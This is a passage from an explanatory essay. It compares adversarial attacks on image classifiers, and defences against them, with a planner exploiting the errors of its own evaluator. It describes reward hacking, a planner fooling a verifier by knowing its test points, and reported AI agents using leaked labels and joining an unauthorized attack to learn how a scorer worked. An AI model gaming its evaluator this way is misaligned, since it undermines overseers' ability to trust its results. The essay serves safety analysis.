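The other response is to repeat each query and average the results. With ten repeats per query, Square Attack's failure rate on ImageNet fell from 35.3% to 17.1% within the same limit of 10,000 queries. NES did slightly worse with repeats because it could take only a tenth as many steps. Even unlimited averaging gives the average score over many noisy copies of the picture rather than the original score, so the attack has to search using this smoothed score.

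Qin and colleagues tested noise of size 0.02 against attackers who tuned their step sizes and number of repeats. With the noise, NES failed on 24.5% of pictures on ResNet-50, Bandits on 53.6% and Square Attack on 10.1%. Without it, none of the three failed on more than 2%. The noise lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 74.9% to 73.0%.

Dashtbani and colleagues proposed a defence that distorts the scores without affecting accuracy. The classifier computes a raw score for each class and then converts these into probabilities. The defence multiplies all the raw scores by the same random number m before the conversion, with a new m for every query. If p₁ and p₂ are the original probabilities of two classes, their ratio changes to

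p₁′ / p₂′ = (p₁ / p₂)ᵐ

Since m is positive, the more probable class stays ahead, so the label never changes, but the size of the lead becomes almost meaningless. With two classes at 60% and 40%, the leading class gets 55% when m is 0.5 and 98% when m is 10.

They tested this defence and input noise on ResNet-50, with up to 10,000 queries per picture. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | NES | Bandits | Square Attack | SignHunter |
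|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise of 0.02 | 2.1 points | 83.8% | 53.3% | 75.5% | 52.2% |
| Rescaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | None | 57.8% | 54.2% | 59.6% | 24.5% |
| Rescaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | None | 56.9% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 21.4% |

Square Attack's remaining successes under the widest range took 14 queries on average, compared with 74 on the undefended classifier. Most were probably on pictures that an early random pattern could get misclassified without much guidance from the scores.

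The attacks in the table were not adapted to the defences. When Square Attack queried each picture ten times and averaged the results, its success rate on a smaller classifier rose from 40.5% to 55.5% with the narrow range and from 36.3% to 42.5% with the wide one. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could remove the effect of the randomness completely by repeating queries enough times. They also point out that rescaling has little effect on attacks that use only labels. One such attack averaged 686 queries on an undefended ResNet-50, so an attacker could ignore the scrambled scores and stay well within the usual query limit.

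The defence makes confidence scores less trustworthy for ordinary users. On the smaller classifier, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy rose from 2.7 percentage points to 4.0 with the narrow range and 4.5 with the wide one. This could be a serious problem in medicine, for example, where a doctor may want to act only on confident predictions.

### Pointing the search the wrong way

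An attacker can't average away a false score that is the same every time. A 2022 defence called AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) alters scores in this consistent way, so that the attacker's loss repeatedly rises and falls as the attack makes progress. A search that only accepts improvements gets stuck in the first trough.

Dashtbani and colleagues broke this defence with an attack they call Pendulum. When the search has made no progress for ten steps, it starts looking for changes that make the loss worse. When it gets stuck at the top of the wave, it goes back to looking for changes that improve the loss. Against a defended classifier, Pendulum raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%, although successful attacks took an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115.

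Gradient confusion, Javeri and colleagues' defence, also gives the same answer each time a query is repeated. The owner has the weights and can compute the direction the attacker wants to go. For each query, a program looks for false probabilities whose slopes point as far as possible from that direction. It must keep the top label and can change the probabilities only by a limited total amount.

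The defence cut Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 99.4% to 30.7% on a ResNet-18 and from 97.9% to 33.8% on a vision transformer. SignHunter's rate fell from 99.0% to 14.5% on the ResNet-18. The classifiers were as accurate as before on ordinary pictures, but each prediction took about 15% longer, and the defence distorted the scores more than any other in the comparison.

It isn't clear why the defence works so well. On small pictures, the false direction averaged only 25 to 28 degrees from the true one. A theorem in the paper implies that for tiny random steps, an angle of 27 degrees causes a search to misjudge at least 27/180, or 15%, of its proposals. That seems too few to explain such a large drop, since a search that judges 85% of proposals correctly should still make progress. Javeri and colleagues say that the angles don't establish the cause.

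They also tested averaging and Pendulum against their defence on the vision transformer. Averaging succeeded on 24.0% of pictures and Pendulum on 30.1%, compared with 33.8% for ordinary Square Attack. Averaging could hardly have helped, since every repeat uses up a query and gives the same answer. An attack that uses only labels would be a more serious test, because the defence doesn't change the labels.

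### Looking for near-duplicates

Some owners might prefer to catch the attacker. Qin and colleagues describe two earlier defences that store past queries and compare each new one with them, because an attack submits many nearly identical pictures and ordinary users don't. But an attacker can spread the queries over a longer period, and the owner has to store and search a much longer history, which gets expensive.

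This method would catch someone changing one test answer at a time, but it would probably miss the majority-vote attack on a leaderboard, which submits random sets of answers. Two such sets agree on only about half the questions, so they look less alike than the submissions of two honest entrants with good models.

### Fewer bits, less overfitting

Labiad and colleagues based a training method, BBoxER, on limiting leaked information. It improves a language model by random search, making a small change to the model's weights and running the changed model on the whole training set. The search uses only the result of a comparison, such as whether the new version did better than the best so far, and has no access to the scores themselves.

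After b such comparisons, the search can have reached at most 2ᵇ different models, so the adaptive bound applies. For a training set of s examples, an error of at most ε and a failure probability of δ, the number of steps may be at most

b ≤ (ln δ + 2sε²) / ln 2 − 1

The formula doesn't include the number of weights, so a search could change a billion weights and still not overfit much if it made few comparisons. Labiad and colleagues put the limit for GSM8K, with its 7,473 training problems, at 100 to 150 steps. Running three separate searches and picking the best result allows about three times as many steps in total, because each search makes only a third of the comparisons.

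The guarantee is loose. At 95% confidence, 150 steps on GSM8K allow a gap of up to 8.5 points between accuracy on the training problems and true accuracy, which is larger than the improvements on the test problems. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights went from 80.0% to 82.9% after 150 steps and 83.6% after 300, and a Llama model with 8 billion weights went from 55.0% to 55.2% and then 56.7%. Still, accuracy on problems not used in the search kept rising, even beyond the number of steps that the theory allows.

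The comparisons also limit leakage, since 150 yes/no results can't identify more than 150 yes/no labels. Labiad and colleagues tested whether an outsider could tell from the finished model which problems had been in the training set. After ordinary training that raised accuracy by 3.8 points, the outsider scored 0.608 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After 1,200 steps of BBoxER, which raised accuracy by 3.9 points, the outsider scored 0.505.

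But these bounds, like the Ladder's, cover only one kind of evaluator error. They limit how far a score on a sample can differ from the same evaluator's average score on all such cases. Suppose the warehouse robot's planner is choosing a general rule for loading vans, and the network that predicts damage scores each rule on 5,000 recorded deliveries. If the planner makes only 100 comparisons, the winning rule can't be fitted very closely to those particular deliveries, so the network's average prediction should be similar for new ones. But if the network overrates plans that put glassware under paving stones, it will overrate them on new deliveries too, and the planner may choose such a rule after a single comparison without violating the bound.

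### Restrictions on a planner

The defences for image classifiers distort the scores but keep the label the same. This hinders an attacker, who has to compare the scores of slightly different pictures, but not a user who submits one picture and wants the correct label. An honest planner also has to compare the scores of different plans, so distorting them would hinder it too.

Random rescaling would therefore make most planners useless. Suppose two plans deserve scores of 0.6 and 0.7, and the evaluator multiplies each by its own random number between 0.5 and 10. The planner then prefers the worse plan 42% of the time. Gradient confusion would be no better, because it hides the direction in which the score rises, and a planner needs that direction to find good plans as well as overrated ones. If the evaluator could tell the two apart, it could give the overrated plans lower scores. Looking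 for near-duplicates wouldn't help an owner either, since any planner that improves a plan by small steps constantly produces them.

Noise is less damaging, because a planner can average it away or make larger changes to its plans, though this takes more queries. Noise may even help a little against errors that disappear when the plan changes slightly, as with the noisy copies in evolution strategies, but an error that affects a wide range of similar plans would remain.

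All of these restrictions also need a barrier between the planner and the evaluator. A commercial service's server provides one, but a planner with a built-in evaluator has none. A developer can still limit the search, for example by stopping it after 1,000 proposals, but this loses good plans along with bad ones. The agents in Wen and colleagues' study used lucky seeds and leaked labels under every practical cap, so a limit that leaves room for useful work may also leave room for exploitation.

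Developers can more easily restrict an evaluator that the planner doesn't need during its search. They could keep a separate set of test cases and use it once, on the final plan. With 10,000 cases, the score will be within 1.4 percentage points of the evaluator's true average with 95% confidence, however many queries the planner made to other evaluators. Wen and colleagues similarly recommend testing the ideas of automated research agents on entirely new datasets. The new cases have to be different enough to expose methods that exploit patterns in the data. On the maths and coding tasks, such methods also did well on test problems from other sources or difficulty levels, so testing on those problems wouldn't have caught them.

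## Where does the comparison between attacker and planner fail?

An attacker looks for a model's mistakes on purpose, whereas a planner only looks for high scores. In 2022, AI alignment researchers began a long debate about whether this difference matters. Both sides accepted that evaluators make errors, but they disagreed about which planners would search for those errors.

### A planner rewarded for fooling its evaluator

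Suppose a designer builds a system from a planner that proposes plans and an evaluator that grades them, and gives the planner only the aim of getting the highest grade. Some possible plans would fool the evaluator. If one of them would get a higher grade than every plan that doesn't fool it, then the plan that best meets the planner's aim is one that fools the evaluator, and the designer has built the planner to work against the evaluator.

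The planner doesn't have to tamper with the evaluator for this to happen. The evaluator may be a calculation inside the planner. Choosing a simpler goal doesn't help much. "Plant five flowers" is easy to understand, but the planner maximizes an estimate of how well a plan achieves it, and that estimate can be badly wrong for some plans.

The number of possible plans matters more. With 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans, and the evaluator must not badly overrate any of them. If the planner instead makes a single choice among ten fixed actions, the evaluator only has to avoid badly overrating those ten.

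The argument relies on the optimizer's curse, which means that the option with the highest estimate tends to be overestimated. A known remedy is to discount high estimates, especially where errors tend to be large. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1. Plan A scores 6, but errors for plans of its kind have a variance of 4, so its expected quality is 6/(1 + 4) = 1.2. Plan B scores 3, but errors for plans of its kind have a variance of 0.5, so its expected quality is 3/(1 + 0.5) = 2. A planner that applies the discount correctly picks plan B.

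If the planner wrongly assumes an error variance of 0.5 for plan A too, it expects plan A to have a quality of 4 and picks it. The remedy therefore fails for plans where the planner is wrong about its own uncertainty, and a wide search is likely to find such plans.

### Using a score without aiming for it

People who make this argument object to planners that aim for a high evaluation, not to every planner that uses evaluations. Suppose two warehouse robots use the same network to predict what share of the parcels will arrive intact. One aims for the highest prediction, while the other aims for intact parcels and uses the network to check the few loading plans it thinks of. If both learned that the network overrates plans that put glassware under paving stones, the first would have a reason to use such a plan and the second would have a reason to avoid it.

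The second robot may still compare three plans and choose the one the network happens to overrate. But it isn't trying to find overrated plans, and if it can think about its own planning, it has a reason to avoid methods that would produce them. People who know they are easily persuaded don't ask a salesman for his most convincing proposal. Similarly, the robot could predict that the top scorer among a billion plans would probably be one the network overrates, and decide not to search that way.

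If this is right, the evaluator only has to be reliable on the plans that the robot has some reason to consider, not on every possible plan.

### What separates the two robots?

Critics asked for a definition that separates the better kind of planner from the design it was supposed to replace. One sketch was a short program that starts with an empty plan, draws five possible changes from a learned model, and predicts the consequences of each. It keeps a change if that raises the predicted amount of whatever the planner is meant to produce, and it repeats this until it finds no further improvement. The critics objected that this program also just keeps raising a score, so it looked like the old design.

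It is also essentially the random search that attackers use on image classifiers, applied to plans instead of images. If both robots drew the same proposals and kept those with higher scores, they would end up with the same plan, whatever their aims.

Defenders of the distinction replied that the robots would generate different proposals. Rewarding a robot for intact parcels trains it to consider padding and weight, but rewarding it for high predictions may also train it to study the network that makes them. The defenders admitted they still had no satisfactory general definition.

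If the difference lies in what training teaches a planner to propose, a designer still has to get the training right. If the robot's trainers reward it whenever a camera shows undamaged boxes at the end of a journey, it may learn to value the boxes instead of their contents and deliver broken glass in undamaged boxes. This robot hasn't fooled an evaluator, since it is doing what it learned to value, but the customer is no better off than if it had.

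The critics concluded that a fair comparison has to weigh an evaluator's errors against errors in the aims a planner learns. Defenders answered that a planner aiming for high scores has both problems, because its designer has to train it too. They added that a planner with slightly wrong aims has no reason to make them worse, while one that aims for a high score has a reason to look for the evaluator's largest errors.

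The critics also pointed out that an evaluator doesn't need to be perfect if the planner can't find its errors. How hard those errors are to find is an empirical question, and attack experiments measure this for image classifiers.

### Does safety require resistance to attack?

Some participants questioned whether a safe system needs to resist attack. A public chatbot does, because some of its users will try to mislead it. But they argued that a system trying to break its own safeguards is already unsafe, so the designer made the mistake before the attack began.

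The usual reply is that a planner can attack an evaluator without malice. In one common design, one network predicts the results of actions, another suggests actions, and a third estimates how good the results are. The planner searches many sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest estimate. None of the networks has a harmful objective, but together they search for situations where the third network's estimate is unusually high, including some where it is wrong.

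Sceptics accepted that such a planner could exploit the evaluator's errors but doubted that it would. It could search in many directions, and they expected it to favour those that helped with the task because its training had rewarded it for doing the task.

One counterargument was that training could leave the planner with a habit of trying odd things. If the planner tries something odd and the third network greatly overrates the result, the high estimates reinforce the habit until the trainers label that result as bad. The label corrects the network's estimate but may not discourage the habit. If the robot later works in a new warehouse, where the network makes new errors, the habit could lead the robot to them. Both sides were reasoning about hypothetical training, so the exchange doesn't show how strong such a habit would be.

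### A different test

Another objection is that adversarial examples are a poor guide to Goodhart's law. An adversary picks an input because the model gets it wrong, while a planner picks an input because its score is high. The two problems may share little beyond the fact that models do badly on some inputs.

On this view, successful attacks are also unsurprising, since an attacker can fool any imperfect classifier. Suppose a two-label classifier is 99% accurate, and the attacker has another that is 99.9% accurate and makes unrelated mistakes. The attacker looks for inputs on which the two disagree, and the first classifier is wrong on about 10 out of 11 of them.

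This doesn't explain the results on images, though. The attacks showed that undefended classifiers usually have an error within a tiny distance of nearly every picture they label correctly, and a 1% error rate on ordinary pictures doesn't imply that.

The objection came with a proposal for a more direct test. A program receives examples of inputs and their values under a hidden function, and must pick the input with the highest true value. Its loss is the gap between that maximum and the true value of its choice. To make the test more realistic, most inputs would have negative values, and the program could decline to choose and score zero. Some of the example values would be wrong, and the program might have to choose from a region with few or no examples.

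An adversarial example is then an unusual special case, in which someone inspects the program's model and gives the program only two inputs to choose from, one of them picked to fool it. A planner normally has many more options, which can make it safer because it may be able to choose one whose quality is already known. The molecule searches come close to this test, but they used another weak model to measure true quality.

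Until such tests exist for realistic planners, attack results can serve as a rough guide, adjusted for the differences between the two situations.

### When the plan deserves its score

Because a planner has no perturbation budget, a higher score may reflect a better plan, an error or some of each.

If half of the 10,000 switches in the earlier example affected true quality exactly as the score indicates, and the other half didn't affect it at all, a planner that flips one switch at a time would still reach a score of 10 after about 1,250 queries. If it met the two kinds of switch equally often, true quality would rise by about 5. The planner would overestimate the plan by a factor of two, but the plan would still be much better than the one it started with. In the original example, the same number of queries raised the score without improving the plan.

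The result is worse if exploiting the network's errors uses up something the plan needs, because true quality then falls as the score rises. For example, if the network gives higher scores to vans with parcels arranged by colour, the robot may spend an hour sorting them and deliver everything late.

Image attacks overstate how much of a planner's score gain comes from evaluator error. But the texture changes that fooled adversarially trained networks suggest that a planner may be able to reach more errors than success rates under a small budget indicate.

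### Two ways to raise a score

The attacker starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly, and it can change that label within the perturbation budget only by exploiting an error in the classifier. A planner can raise its score by exploiting an error in the evaluator or by improving the plan, and it may find the improvements first.

Suppose that 20% of the changes a planner proposes to a mediocre plan would improve it, and another 1% would exploit an error in the evaluator. Of the changes that raise the score, about one in 21 is an exploit. As the plan gets better, real improvements become harder to find. Once only 0.5% of proposals are real improvements and 1% are still exploits, two out of three changes that raise the score are exploits. Attack results are therefore more misleading about a short search than about a long one that has used up the real improvements. This may partly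 explain why true quality can rise at first and fall later.

A planner's incentive to exploit an evaluator also depends on what the evaluator is for. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers exploitation more likely when a helper model directly provides the main system's training signal, and less likely when the main system pursues a goal that has little to do with the helper's output. For example, the helper might be an interpretability tool, which examines a network's internal workings, used only to check whether the main system has developed an optimization process with its own goal. In the best case, the essay suggests, developers could steer the optimization away from inputs that might fool the helper.

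An attacker always has an incentive to exploit the evaluator's errors, so attack results overstate the risk from a planner that uses scores as advice. They are a better guide to the risk from a planner that aims only for a high score.

### Noise and plausible plans

Most score-only attacks propose noise, stripes or coloured squares, which ordinary photographs don't contain. But a planner may propose plans like the ones people make. If it learned from people experienced at loading vans, it will probably put paving stones on the floor and glassware on top. An evaluator trained on ordinary plans should make fewer large errors on proposals like these.

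If one plausible plan in ten million triggers a large error, a planner that draws 10,000 plausible plans has a 0.1% chance of drawing one that triggers it. But this assumes the planner keeps proposing plausible plans. In an adaptive search, each change starts from the last accepted plan, so the search can gradually move away from anything a person would do. Reinforcement learning can also change what the planner proposes in the first place.

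Critics in the 2022 debate also argued that a planner that considers only two or three plans isn't guaranteed to be safe, because safety depends on how it came up with them. They noted that people consider few plans at a time and still fall for scams and destructive ideologies. The reply was that a scammer has usually worked to make the scam persuasive. That doesn't apply to people who arrive at a destructive ideology on their own while trying to answer a hard question.

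Plausible errors are also harder to notice. Anyone can see that a picture of static isn't a digit, but a sensible-looking loading plan may have a flaw that only shows on a bumpy road. Suppose one absurd plan in 100 has a serious error that the evaluator misses, and a human reviewer catches 99% of these. One absurd plan in 10,000 then gets past both checks. If only one plausible plan in 2,000 has such an error, but the reviewer catches just 20% of them, four plausible plans in 10,000 get through, so the robot would carry out four times as many bad plans even though the errors are 20 times rarer.

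Results from noise-based attacks therefore probably overstate how often a planner with plausible proposals encounters an evaluator error, and understate how often a human reviewer misses one.

### Pixels and parcels

Many attacks rely on scores that change smoothly with the brightness of each pixel, but a plan may not allow such small changes. For example, a delivery van can drop off one parcel before or after another, but there is no intermediate order to try.

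Many plans also contain far fewer numbers than a picture. The tiny slopes that add up to 0.75 over a picture's 150,528 numbers would add up to only 0.00075 over the 150 numbers of a robot's plan. To change the score by the same amount, each number in the plan would need about a thousand times as much effect. The usual explanation of adversarial examples, in which many tiny errors add up, therefore applies poorly to short plans. An evaluator of short plans can still have large errors, but the planner has to find them individually.

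A short plan also has fewer neighbours to test. A van with 60 parcels has 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 possible swaps. At ten milliseconds per query, the robot can score every one in about 18 seconds, without needing the score to be smooth. It can still get stuck if improving the score requires several swaps at once.

Some plans vary continuously, such as the forces a robot applies with its motors. Others, such as large computer programs, can have as many parts as an image, though changing one character may stop the program from working. When a planner's plans are short or made of separate choices, the image results probably overstate how easily it finds errors by small steps.

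### The price of a query

Attackers are usually limited to 10,000 queries. At ten milliseconds per plan, a planner with a built-in evaluator reaches that number in 100 seconds and can make 8.64 million queries in a day. A success rate measured at 10,000 queries may therefore greatly understate what the planner will find. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* lists the computing resources available for developing an exploit as one factor that makes an exploit more likely.

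Real trials are much slower. If loading a van and driving it round a test track takes 20 minutes, the robot can test 72 plans a day. At that rate, a targeted image attack that needs 2,859 queries would take about 40 days.

A real trial also gives better information than the network does. If the robot drives round the track with the glassware under the paving stones, the glass breaks, whatever the network predicted. Errors remain only where the trial doesn't reveal the damage, such as a hairline crack that nobody notices during unloading. But a failed trial does real damage, so the robot can't try everything.

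A designer decides how many queries a planner gets, and competition may push that number up. Some participants in the 2022 debate feared that a developer who limited a planner's search would lose out to one who didn't. Others replied that an exhaustive search wastes effort, because the designer also has to protect the evaluator against terrible plans that a sensible planner would never consider. This reply is less persuasive against a moderate increase in search, since a few thousand extra queries to a fast evaluator take almost no compute.

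### A planner that studies its evaluator

All the score-only results assume that the planner learns about the evaluator only from its scores. A capable planner might also learn about it by reading its documentation, reasoning about how its designers probably built it, or training a surrogate.

Knowing how a verifier chooses its test points can replace a search. A planner that sees only whether a function passed may need many attempts to fool the verifier with 101 evenly spaced test points. If it knows the spacing, it can submit −sin²(100πx) and pass on its first attempt. The number of queries a random search needs therefore doesn't predict how many this planner needs.

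*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* says that situational awareness, a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, also makes exploitation more likely. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports findings from a study by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. AI agents that joined an unauthorized attack in a security evaluation most often did so, according to the study, to learn how the scorer worked.

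A designer could try to improve the evaluator as the planner becomes more capable, on the grounds that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. But that advantage may disappear when the planner knows how the evaluator judges and designs its plans accordingly.

The same knowledge would also help a planner recognise plans that its evaluator overrates. The robot that aims for intact parcels could then avoid such plans, but the robot that aims for high predictions could seek them out. Score-only attacks understate the risk for the second robot, probably by more as its planner becomes more capable.

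| Difference | In an image attack | For a planner | Effect on estimates of the planner's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a higher score means | An error, because the budget keeps the true class fixed | Perhaps a better plan | Overstated, although a planner can also reach errors outside any budget |
| Aim and starting point | Seeks an error from a correctly judged picture | Seeks a high score by any route | Overstated, especially for short searches and planners that treat scores as advice |
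| Proposals | Noise, stripes and squares | Often plausible plans | Overstated for how often errors occur, understated for how often people miss them |
| Smoothness and length | Many numbers that can change slightly | Often fewer parts, some of them separate choices | Mostly overstated |
| Cost of a query | Usually a limit of 10,000 | Almost nothing with a built-in evaluator, a lot with real trials | Understated with a built-in evaluator, overstated with real trials |
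| Knowledge of the evaluator | Only the scores | Perhaps how the evaluator works | Understated for a capable planner that aims for the score |
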